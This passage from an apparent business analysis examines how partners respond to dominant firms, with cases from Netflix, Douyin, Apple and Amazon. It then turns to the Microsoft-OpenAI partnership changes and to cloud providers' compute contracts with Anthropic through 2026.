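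In both cases, the partners paid for an alternative while the market was still young and they had no existing business with the leader to lose. They were also few enough to share the cost. They did not take away anything the leader already had.

### The studios and Netflix

The film and television studios that supplied Netflix did withdraw work from it. Netflix had built its streaming service largely on their films and series, and from 2013 it competed with them by releasing major series of its own. In August 2017 Disney announced that it would stop supplying Netflix with new films from 2019 and start its own streaming service. WarnerMedia moved *Friends* from Netflix to its own service at the beginning of 2020, and NBCUniversal did the same with *The Office* a year later. The studios gave up large licence fees to do this. Netflix had reportedly paid about $100 million to keep *Friends* for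 2019 alone.

Netflix kept growing, from fewer than 120 million subscribers at the end of 2017 to more than 200 million at the end of 2020, although the pandemic helped. It knew when its licences would run out, so it had years to prepare, and it spent heavily on its own productions. The studios found streaming expensive. Disney's streaming business lost about $4 billion in its 2022 financial year, and from 2023 Disney and Warner were licensing older series to Netflix again.

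Of these cases, this one most resembles a cloud provider withdrawing compute from an AI developer whose models compete with its own. On the withdrawal condition, the studios gave up income without holding Netflix back much, because it replaced much of the lost supply. But each studio mainly wanted programmes for its own service, and would have had reason to keep them from a smaller streaming company too. Netflix's success had shown the studios that streaming was worth entering, so its lead contributed at least indirectly to their withdrawal. Netflix may also have given its suppliers another grievance. *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) cites research finding that Netflix favours its own productions over equally popular licensed ones in its Top 10 rankings.

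### Partners that turned on a growing guest

Chinese social media provides a clearer example of partners reacting to a company's success. *The Complementor's Dilemma* (Liu, Hummel and colleagues) traces the rise of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, from its launch in 2016. Douyin at first depended on two much larger networks, WeChat and Weibo. More than 56% of its users first downloaded it because friends had shared its videos on those networks.

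Douyin avoided provoking WeChat and Weibo by staying a video tool at first and not building a social network. When WeChat lost interest in short videos, Douyin began to pursue Weibo's users while strengthening its links with WeChat. By September 2018 it had grown from 0.75 million users to 208 million. WeChat and Weibo eventually blocked the sharing of its videos, but by then Douyin had enough users of its own to keep growing.

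The two networks tolerated Douyin while it was small, which fits a provoked withdrawal, and they seem to have waited too long. But Liu and colleagues stress that few companies manage such a transition, and a company whose hosts had successfully blocked it early on would be much less well known. An AI developer would also find it harder to outgrow a cloud provider, because it would still need compute however many users it had.

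### Partners that complained and stayed

The PC makers that defied IBM were much more cautious with Microsoft. In 1996 Compaq removed the icon for Microsoft's web browser from some of its computers. Microsoft threatened to end Compaq's Windows licence, and Compaq put the icon back, according to the trial judge's findings in the US antitrust case against Microsoft. The judge also cited a 1997 letter in which a Hewlett-Packard manager told Microsoft that the company would have chosen another supplier if it could have. Both companies had been in the group of nine in 1988. They still had only a handful of large competitors to coordinate with, but this time they had no substitute for Windows, because their customers wanted programs that ran only on it.

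PC makers that used processors from Intel, the dominant supplier, had a partial substitute in AMD, whose chips ran the same programs, and many bought from both. Intel also gave other companies less reason to leave. *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) cites field research in which Intel generally avoided competing with companies that built devices around its processors. Intel wanted them to keep investing in products that made its own more useful.

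App developers have long complained about Apple's commission of up to 30% and about the apps it releases to compete with theirs. Spotify complained to the European Commission in 2019, and the Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion in 2024. Spotify stayed in Apple's store throughout. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 after Apple removed the game for avoiding the commission, and then spent years trying to get back in. Both companies already sold to Android users, but that didn't help them reach people with iPhones. *Friends or foes?*, a survey of how platform owners compete with the businesses they host, finds that antitrust action has rarely helped companies in this position outside a few high-profile cases.

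### What sellers and app developers do when the platform competes with them

Zhu and Liu measured how sellers reacted when Amazon entered their markets. In June 2013 they collected data on 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered on Amazon's site. Ten months later, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. It had mostly chosen popular products with good reviews, and tended to avoid those that needed more work from the seller, such as answering customers' questions.

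They then paired each of those products with a similar one that Amazon had left alone. Sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to drop a product if Amazon had started selling it. But they had dropped more than 40% of the products in both groups. If 40% would have gone anyway and 46% went, then

40 ÷ 46 ≈ 87%

of the departures had nothing to do with Amazon's entry. Anyone who looked only at the affected products would have blamed Amazon for all of them.

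The effect on a seller's whole business was larger. Zhu and Liu found that 954 affected sellers cut the number of products they listed by 24.1% relative to 1,527 unaffected sellers, and became slightly less likely to use Amazon's warehouses and delivery. The data covered only Amazon, so sellers may have moved some of the products they dropped to eBay or another site.

The threat of competition from a dominant firm can be enough to change its partners' behaviour. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied this threat using the fact that Google often follows Apple. They identified 31 occasions between 2007 and 2015 when Apple released an app or feature that competed with outside developers. Google entered the same market in 84% of these cases, so Android developers could expect Google to follow when Apple moved first.

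Wen and Zhu studied three such markets, including flashlight and podcast apps, and compared the threatened developers with others in the same categories. The threatened developers updated the exposed apps 5.1% less and raised their prices by 1.8%, apparently to earn what they could while they still could. They stayed on Android, updating their other apps 4% more and releasing between 3% and 10% more new ones. Developers with popular apps instead improved the exposed ones faster. An earlier paper, *How Do Complementors Respond to the Threat of Platform Owner Entry?* (Wen and Zhu, 2016), also looked at what happened once Google had actually entered. Developers cut their work on the affected apps further, but again did not withdraw completely.

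*Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi, 2024) tested whether having an alternative platform matters. In September 2017 Apple released Files, an app for organising documents. The study took the 100 apps most similar to Files and separated developers that also had apps on Google's store from those that sold only through Apple.

Developers with apps only on Apple's store more than doubled their updates to the affected apps. Those already on Google's store became 14% less likely to keep their affected apps available on Apple's. They updated their apps on Google's store 83% more often, and by the end of the study had about 30% more apps there than similar developers that Files had not affected. Developers had barely reacted when Microsoft and SanDisk released file apps on Apple's store, so the arrival of a large new competitor does not fully explain the reaction to Files.

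This evidence covers one event over 14 months. Developers also choose how many stores to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how easily they could move staff between projects. Still, the result matches what Compaq and Hewlett-Packard did, and suggests a business customer already using two AI developers' models would move away from one of them much more readily than a customer using only one.

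### What separates leaving from staying

The cases differ in whether the partners had a usable substitute, how many of them there were, and whether the leader competed with them.

| Case | Usable substitute | Partners | Did the leader compete with them? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC makers and IBM, 1988 | The old AT bus | Nine | Yes | Refused the new design |
| Phone makers and Microsoft, 1998 | Psion's system | Three, plus Psion | Not yet | Built an alternative |
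| Car makers and Google, 2015 | HERE | Three | Potentially | Bought an alternative |
| Studios and Netflix, from 2017 | Their own services, at a loss | Several, acting separately | Yes | Withdrew, then returned |
| PC makers and Windows, 1990s | None | A few large ones | Not in making PCs | Complained and stayed |
| App developers and Apple | None for reaching iPhone users | Very many | Yes | Complained and stayed |

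Whether partners had a substitute is the only factor that matches their response in every row. App developers stayed with Apple even though it competed with them, and phone makers organised against Microsoft before it had much of a phone business. Competition from the dominant firm gives partners a motive to turn against it, but they still need a substitute.

Having few partners seems to matter mainly when the substitute is expensive and the partners have to pay for it together, as with Symbian and HERE. The studios were rich enough to act alone. There were few large PC makers, but that didn't help them against Windows, because they couldn't easily have persuaded thousands of software companies to rewrite their programs.

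Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and it is easier to tell in hindsight whether a partner had a usable substitute. The studios thought they had one in 2017, but their later losses suggest that it was worse than they expected.

### How far the famous cases mislead

Well-known cases probably make withdrawal look more common than it is, because people write less about partners that complain but renew their contracts. Leyden's study reduces this problem by covering 22 occasions between 2016 and 2021 when Apple entered a market in its own app store, including many that attracted little attention. Leyden compared the apps in each market with similar ones on Google's store.

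After Apple entered a market, about 22% fewer new apps appeared. Leyden found no detectable change in the number of apps that left. The margin of error runs from roughly 12% fewer departures to 17% more, which rules out a mass exit. So outsiders were more likely to stay away than existing developers were to leave. Developers that remained shifted from free apps towards paid ones. These are averages, and many markets showed no detectable effect on most of what Leyden measured.

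Individual cases can therefore support very different conclusions. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, which followed 6,620 apps, found that other developers of photography apps became more innovative after Google released its Photos app in 2015. That case alone would suggest that partners welcome competition from the leader, whereas Files would suggest that those with an alternative gradually leave.

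The larger studies are also biased when applied to AI, because the partners they cover are mostly small sellers and developers, none of which could hurt Amazon, Apple or Google by leaving. Amazon or Microsoft could seriously hurt an AI developer that rents their data centres, so they may expect to achieve more by withdrawing than an app developer would. Of the partners discussed here, only the studios, WeChat and Weibo had that kind of power over the leader's existing business. The leader or challenger survived in both the studios' case and the WeChat and Weibo case, but these cases became famous partly because it did.

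## Why did Microsoft and OpenAI loosen their partnership?

OpenAI wanted more compute than Microsoft was willing to build for it and wanted to sell through Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in stages and got something in return each time. Microsoft also reduced its reliance on OpenAI's technology, mostly by adding other models. There is little sign that it tried to slow OpenAI down.

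### The partnership before 2025

Microsoft entered the partnership partly to catch up with Google, then the leader. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, warned colleagues in an email that the company was years behind Google in large-scale machine learning. The email became public during the US antitrust case against Google. A month after Scott sent it, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, then a small research laboratory. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, OpenAI could operate only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft became the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses.

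OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two months later Microsoft announced a much larger investment, reportedly $10 billion. Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine and its office software, where it sells them as an assistant called Copilot.

Unusually, Microsoft's licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined roughly as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's own board would decide when AGI had arrived, so Microsoft could lose access to new models just when they became most valuable. This resembles the situation Fearon described, in which one side expects to be weaker later and cannot rely on the other to stay generous.

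On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Microsoft only shortly before the public announcement. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Three days later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned as chief executive within days. Nadella also told an interviewer that Microsoft had the people, compute, data and legal rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

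The crisis at OpenAI, whose board had suddenly dismissed its chief executive, gave Microsoft a good reason to depend less on the company. That reason had nothing to do with how far ahead OpenAI was, since the board of a mediocre company can dismiss its head just as suddenly. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and most of the staff of his start-up Inflection to build Microsoft's own AI products and models.

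That July, Microsoft's annual report listed OpenAI as a competitor in both AI and search advertising. Some commentators took this as a sign of a rift, but an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the two companies had always expected to compete. The list is weak evidence either way. Two years later, the companies were competing for more of the same customers, but Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) lists no rivals in its sections on competition.

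### The compute Microsoft chose not to build

According to Ámbito, relations became tenser as OpenAI came to need more compute than Microsoft could provide. In June 2024 OpenAI began to use data centres run by Oracle, a database and cloud company, under an arrangement that included Microsoft. On 21 January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it was giving up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft had also approved OpenAI's plans to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training.

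The same day, OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project with Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. OpenAI later signed a contract with Oracle reportedly worth about $300 billion, and rented more computing capacity from CoreWeave and Google.

Microsoft deliberately passed up some of this business. In early 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that it had dropped data centre projects totalling about 2 gigawatts, and attributed this largely to a decision not to support more of OpenAI's training. In October 2025, Nadella told investors that Microsoft did not want all its demand to be for a single kind of service, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. He added that each time Microsoft turned such business down, the decision felt better the next day.

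It's easy to see the financial risk. Microsoft expects servers and network equipment to last between two and six years, and a building up to 15. If it builds a huge site for one developer's training and the developer moves away, it may struggle to find another tenant before the chips are out of date. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the company's $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts, which comes to

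0.45 × $625 billion ≈ $281 billion

owed over many years by a company that was still losing money.

But Microsoft was still building heavily. The book value of its property and equipment rose from $205 billion to $313 billion in the year to June 2026, according to its *Form 10-K*. Foley (2025), in *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings*, reported that the company expected to be short of cloud capacity until at least June 2026. A year later, Hood said that demand still exceeded supply, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. "Overbuilding" is a slightly misleading name for the worry, because Microsoft seems to have been content to build a great deal so long as many different customers could use the capacity.

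Because of the shortage, Microsoft also had little to lose by refusing, so it didn't need a strong motive. Its refusals are therefore weak evidence of what it thought of OpenAI as a competitor.

### The October 2025 settlement

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a more conventional company, which would make it easier to raise money. It needed Microsoft's agreement, and SoftBank had made part of a large investment conditional on the change. Microsoft could therefore withhold its agreement to get better terms. To gain leverage of their own, OpenAI executives reportedly discussed complaining to the government about anticompetitive conduct by Microsoft. The negotiations took almost a year.

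Microsoft (2025) published the result on 28 October. It received about 27% of the new company, a stake it valued at $135 billion, which implies a value for the whole of

$135 billion ÷ 0.27 = $500 billion

OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and in return Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. The deal also let OpenAI develop some products with third parties and release open-weight models, and it let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with another partner. GeekWire said both sides made concessions, which seems fair.

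The changes to the AGI rules are the most relevant evidence on whether Microsoft feared OpenAI's progress. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* noted that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran to 2032 and covered models built after AGI. If Microsoft feared that a much stronger OpenAI would shut it out, it protected itself by contract and did not need to hold OpenAI back.

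### Amazon and the end of exclusivity

Within a week of the settlement, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of compute from Amazon. In February 2026, according to Index.vn, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion to its compute purchases over eight years. Amazon would also be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

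OpenAI's deal with Amazon tested the October contract. OpenAI could sell many of its products on any cloud, but its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, was to remain exclusive to Azure until AGI. Microsoft insisted that those terms still applied. It considered legal action, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50B Amazon deal*. In an April memo, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, complained that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's reach among business customers.

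Microsoft (2026) announced new terms on 27 April that let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. Amazon's chief executive said that Bedrock, Amazon's catalogue of AI models, would carry OpenAI's models within weeks. The table compares the three sets of terms.

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compute for OpenAI | Microsoft has right of first refusal | No such right, but $250 billion more of Azure | Microsoft remains "primary" cloud partner |
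| OpenAI's sales through other clouds | API only on Azure | API on Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security; most other products anywhere | Everything anywhere, normally on Azure first |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models | To 2030 | To 2032, including models after AGI | To 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Sharing of revenue | Both ways | Continues until experts verify AGI | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft stops paying |

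In return for giving up its exclusive rights in the April deal, Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, whatever progress it made, up to a cap the companies did not disclose. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts that share at 20%. Under the October terms, those payments would have stopped once the experts verified AGI, which was another way OpenAI's success could have cost Microsoft money.

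### How Microsoft made itself less dependent

Microsoft had also been finding other sources of AI models. Suleyman's group released a preview of its first large general-purpose language model in August 2025. In November, soon after the settlement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, it set up a "superintelligence" team under Suleyman.

Anthropic's models were the quicker substitute for OpenAI's because they already existed. GitHub, Microsoft's service for software developers, had offered them alongside OpenAI's since late 2024. In September 2025 Microsoft added them to Copilot in its office software, reportedly after finding that they did better at some spreadsheet and presentation tasks. Microsoft agreed in November to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and in March 2026 it introduced Copilot Cowork, a tool for longer office tasks built with Anthropic's technology. Microsoft's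 results for the quarter to June 2026 included a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic stake, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026).

On an earnings call in July 2026, Nadella described models as one "input" among others, according to *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026). Microsoft's customers were also turning to several models, and the number building with them on Foundry, the company's platform for AI developers, grew fivefold in the year to September 2026, Mint reported.

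Microsoft's loosening of the partnership was ordinary second-sourcing. It wanted to be able to do without OpenAI, but it didn't want to stop using it. In August 2026 a Microsoft executive told staff to use OpenAI's model by default for their own work, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. A company trying to deprive a dangerous competitor of business would be unlikely to do that.

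### Microsoft kept its stake and its best customer

Microsoft still owned about 25% of OpenAI in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Form 10-K*, its share had fallen because of OpenAI's restructuring and fundraising. Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. It recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June, about 7% of its total revenue.

OpenAI's importance to Microsoft's AI business was much greater. Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI provided about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue that year. Where's Your Ed At explained the arithmetic: if the AI business kept growing at the 123% rate Microsoft had reported for March, it earned about $34 billion over the year, and

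$24.1 billion ÷ $34 billion ≈ 71%

The estimate depends on that assumed growth rate, but OpenAI's share would still be more than half if the AI business had earned $45 billion.

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI kept growing after the April deal. In the quarter to September 2026 it was about $10 billion, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, according to Ámbito. The companies have not said how much of this was payment for compute and how much was the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft. Leaked documents put the net revenue share at $866 million for the first nine months of 2025, so compute probably accounts for most of the $10 billion.

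In Emerson's terms, Microsoft came to depend on OpenAI less as a supplier of models and more as a buyer of compute. Its reliance on OpenAI's purchases also made the profit at stake in a real break, m in the withdrawal condition, very large. Microsoft would have put much of its AI revenue at risk, along with the value of its shares, to harm a company that Oracle and Amazon were eager to supply.

### Fear, caution or OpenAI's wish to leave

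The steps that loosened the partnership are separated below by who wanted them. These attributions are partly inferred, since the companies negotiated in private and presented each agreement as good for both.

| Step | Who pushed for it |
|---|---|
| Microsoft builds its own models, from 2024 | Microsoft |
| OpenAI uses Oracle and other suppliers, from 2024 | OpenAI, after Microsoft declined to build enough |
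| Right of first refusal replaces exclusivity, January 2025 | Mainly OpenAI, with Microsoft's consent |
| Anthropic's models in Copilot, September 2025 | Microsoft |
| Restructuring, October 2025 | OpenAI, with Microsoft bargaining over the price |
| Amazon deals, November 2025 and February 2026 | OpenAI and Amazon |
| End of exclusive sales, April 2026 | Mainly OpenAI |

The strongest evidence against fear as the main cause is that Microsoft let OpenAI get compute from Oracle. Microsoft's contract was exclusive until January 2025, so it could have kept OpenAI short of compute by supplying too little and blocking other suppliers. It may not have been free to do this, since OpenAI could have gone to court or to the antitrust authorities, and a shortage would have hurt Microsoft's own investment. But the question is whether withdrawing support was in Microsoft's interest, and these are reasons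 why it wasn't.

The timing of Microsoft's moves is weaker evidence of its motives. In 2024, Microsoft started building its own models and named OpenAI as a competitor. OpenAI was clearly ahead at the time, so Microsoft may have been reacting to its lead. But both steps also came within nine months of OpenAI's board crisis, which explains them at least as well.

The loosening continued after Google and then Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on some measures. If Microsoft had been reacting to whichever company was ahead, it should have become less wary of OpenAI and more wary of Anthropic. Instead, it put Anthropic's technology into more of its products. Fear of OpenAI's lead could still explain the October settlement, because the talks lasted almost a year and began when that lead was larger. It doesn't explain the loosening in April 2026, when OpenAI was asking for more freedom.

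Microsoft's treatment of other developers is also weak evidence that it acted out of fear. It agreed to sell Anthropic $30 billion of compute in November 2025, after turning down some of OpenAI's business. But OpenAI's new commitment a month earlier was more than eight times as large, and a cloud provider worried about relying on one customer would naturally look for others. Nobody outside the companies knows what fraction of each developer's request Microsoft met, so the comparison is incomplete.

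Microsoft's caution about building for a single customer better explains the compute decisions. It fits Nadella's comments to investors and Microsoft's choice to expand quickly while leaving the most specialised projects to Oracle and others. It doesn't explain why Microsoft wanted Anthropic's models in Copilot, or why OpenAI wanted to sell on Amazon's cloud.

Most of the contract changes came about because OpenAI wanted to leave Microsoft, or at least to stop being exclusive. All three changes gave OpenAI more freedom to deal with other companies. OpenAI wanted that freedom partly because Microsoft had refused to build some of the computing capacity it asked for, and a developer whose only cloud provider won't build enough has to look elsewhere. But OpenAI would probably have wanted to sell its models through Amazon even if Microsoft had built everything, since many large companies already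 keep their data and software on Amazon's cloud and would rather buy models there.

OpenAI's success did play a part, mostly by increasing its need for compute. If ChatGPT had attracted a tenth as many users, OpenAI would have needed far less, and Microsoft might well have supplied all of it. Some of Microsoft's refusals may therefore count as provoked under a literal reading of the definition, because they might not have happened if OpenAI had been less successful. But Microsoft would have had the same reason to refuse any customer that asked for so much compute, including one whose models were no threat to its own.

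## Do cloud providers hold back computing power from a developer that competes with them?

Anthropic is a better test of this than OpenAI, because it rents compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and competes with all three. It had less compute than it wanted in 2025 and 2026. News accounts in October 2026 linked the shortfall to the cloud providers increasingly seeing Anthropic as a competitor. However, a general shortage of compute and Anthropic's cautious ordering explain it at least as well, and the providers were promising Anthropic far more capacity during the same period.

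### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file in the United States before it sells shares to the public. In it Anthropic described the large cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Businesses can buy Claude through their existing Google, Amazon or Microsoft cloud accounts. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026.

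The fees are large. Anthropic's revenue for the half-year was $16.3 billion, so about $7.8 billion of it came through the clouds. Its payments to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, when its entire budget for sales, marketing and partnerships was only $120 million. If nearly all of that increase went to the three clouds, they kept about

$2.7 billion ÷ $7.8 billion ≈ 35%

of what these customers paid. The true share is probably somewhat lower, since Anthropic has other sales partners too. Even so, a cloud provider that starved Anthropic of compute would be cutting its own income from reselling Claude.

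Anthropic warned in the prospectus that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. It also said that moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming". In an earlier, confidential draft, it had warned that its compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

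These warnings show that cloud providers could restrict Anthropic, but they are very weak evidence that any has done so. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic listed 88 over 93 pages, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

A stronger claim had appeared in accounts of a leaked draft a few days before publication. dpa-AFX (2026) reported that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from the three clouds "as the companies increasingly view the Claude developer as a competitor". The word "as" suggests that the rivalry was the cause but doesn't establish it, because the clouds could view Anthropic as a competitor and also be short of chips for everybody. dpa-AFX also didn't report how much capacity Anthropic had requested and failed to get.

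Amazon and Google did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked them about the public filing. The closest thing to a denial came in April 2025, when customers of Amazon's Bedrock complained about limits on their use of Claude. Amazon staff had reportedly called the capacity problems a "disaster", according to The Decoder's *AWS reportedly faces customer frustration over Anthropic usage limits*. A spokesperson for Amazon's cloud business said that a lack of capacity was not the cause and that the limits ensured fair access when demand was exceptionally high. Some customers responded to the limits by buying Claude directly from Anthropic, so the limits probably hurt Amazon more than Anthropic.

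### Who has to pay whom

Most of Anthropic's large compute deals are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for an agreed amount of capacity even if it doesn't use it all. For example, Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033. If it had used only $100 billion worth of Google's services by then, it would still owe the remaining $21.3 billion.

The table lists the main contracts. The amounts for the three clouds come from an amended filing of 2 November, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The other details come from the 26 October version, which Tom's Hardware described contract by contract in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

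| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | After a similar breach, or for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
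| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five years for each lease | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In a few cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda misses certain deadlines |

The minimums for the three clouds add up to $276.2 billion. These contracts remove the risk of an empty data centre, which made Microsoft reluctant to build for OpenAI. The publisher in the printing-press example has now promised to pay for the press before the owner installs it, so it can't claim afterwards that it can't afford to pay.

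The contracts also give Anthropic some protection. It pays cloud providers only as they deliver capacity, so a provider that delivers late has to wait for its money. A provider that breaches its contract seriously enough could lose the whole contract.

But a minimum payment doesn't oblige a cloud provider to sell Anthropic more than it has already promised. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, so it often needed more computing power than it had ordered. A cloud provider that wanted to slow it down could honour every contract and still give its own models priority for any extra chips. Rey and Tirole's theory predicts much the same behaviour, which would be very hard for outsiders to detect.

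Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because they come from different versions of the prospectus:

- On 29 September, Reuters reported at least $518 billion with six partners, based on a confidential draft. About 80% of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.
- On 21 October, The Wall Street Journal put potential spending at up to $750 billion, including deals still under negotiation, according to EconoTimes' *WSJ Reports Anthropic's Potential AI Computing Spend Could Reach $750 Billion* (2026).
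- On 26 October, Anthropic left the total blank in its first public filing.
- In early November, it gave the total as $895.4 billion as of 30 September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The payments run to 2045.
- By 12 November, the figure was $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030, as Mint reported.

The public filings are the better guide, since the drafts were unfinished and left out later deals. On the early November total, the three clouds account for

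$276.2 billion ÷ $895.4 billion ≈ 31%

of what Anthropic has committed, so most of the money is going to other suppliers.

### Suppliers that own part of their customer

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Bloomberg's reading of the filing. Amazon owns roughly 9% directly and holds loans it could convert into about another 11%. Its agreement with Anthropic caps its ownership at 12%, although Amazon can waive the cap. Google holds at least 6.6%, with a similar cap of 14.99%. Microsoft's investment is much smaller.

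A cloud provider with a large stake in a developer loses money if it damages that developer. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $190.4 billion in June 2026, according to *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026). If Anthropic's value fell by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $19 billion, which is more than the average of $11 billion a year that Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud.

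A supplier's stake in a developer protects the developer less if the supplier sells a competing product. Suppose Google withheld compute, Anthropic lost $10 billion in value, and some of Anthropic's customers switched to Gemini. Google's 6.6% stake would lose $0.66 billion. Google would more than recover that loss if over 6.6% of the value Anthropic lost went to Google. A small stake therefore deters Google only if nearly all the departing customers would go to someone else, such as OpenAI. But Google would also lose compute sales and resale fees, which might well matter more than the shares.

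Ownership also gives the cloud providers little control. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and it has neither a board seat nor the right to send an observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. The investments have instead brought the cloud providers business. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined such partnerships and found that the investments were, in effect, tied to developers' promises to spend money on the investor's cloud, according to the antitrust analyst Jing, who worked on the investigation.

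The conditions on future funding also tend to reward Anthropic for growing. Amazon will release up to $15 billion in steps as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, and Google has tied $20 billion to performance targets. Broadcom, the chip company behind the leases, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's lease payments as loans that can convert into shares. The interest rate is usually 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. A partner that feared Anthropic's success would be unlikely to choose terms that make support cheaper or more plentiful when Anthropic does well.

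### Renting from a direct competitor

The clearest case of a company supplying compute to a rival is Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI and now develops the Grok models. According to Jing, SpaceX agreed in April 2026 to rent computing capacity to Anthropic in a deal worth $45 billion.

The deal then grew. Anthropic put it at up to $84.5 billion in the leaked draft that Reuters described in September, and at up to $120.5 billion in the October filing. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026. That is about twice Anthropic's average monthly spending on all compute in the first half of the year, which was about $1.5 billion, or $8.95 billion in total over the six months.

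Most of the headline figure is not a firm commitment. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. From then on Anthropic is really committed to only about

3 months × $3.1 billion = $9.3 billion

at any time. Observer treated the exit as valuable flexibility for Anthropic, since it is dealing with a direct competitor. But SpaceX can use the exit as well. The three large clouds would have to break a contract to take back capacity they had promised, whereas SpaceX would only have to give notice. Replacing that much compute within 90 days would probably be impossible in a shortage.

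Jing was also concerned that a compute supplier can see how much computing power its customer uses and when the customer is training new models, which is useful information for a competitor. Another concern was that SpaceX might compete less hard against Anthropic now that it profits from Anthropic's success. Jing considered both concerns more serious because of SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Claude Code.

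SpaceX has a financial reason to supply a stronger competitor. At $3.1 billion a month, the deal with Anthropic would bring in about $37 billion a year, and SpaceX would take the chips back only if it believed its own models could earn more with them. It could still stop supplying Anthropic, because other developers might pay a similar price during a shortage, although few could afford the whole contract. So far, though, SpaceX has more than doubled the size of the deal while Anthropic was among the leading developers.

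### Other chips and other landlords

Anthropic has tried to reduce its suppliers' leverage by running its models on four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and processors from Nvidia and AMD. It told investors that it manages them as "a single, fungible pool", with software sending each job to the chips that suit it best. According to Mint, the analyst Patrick Moorhead said that a customer that can move work across four platforms negotiates very differently from one that can't.

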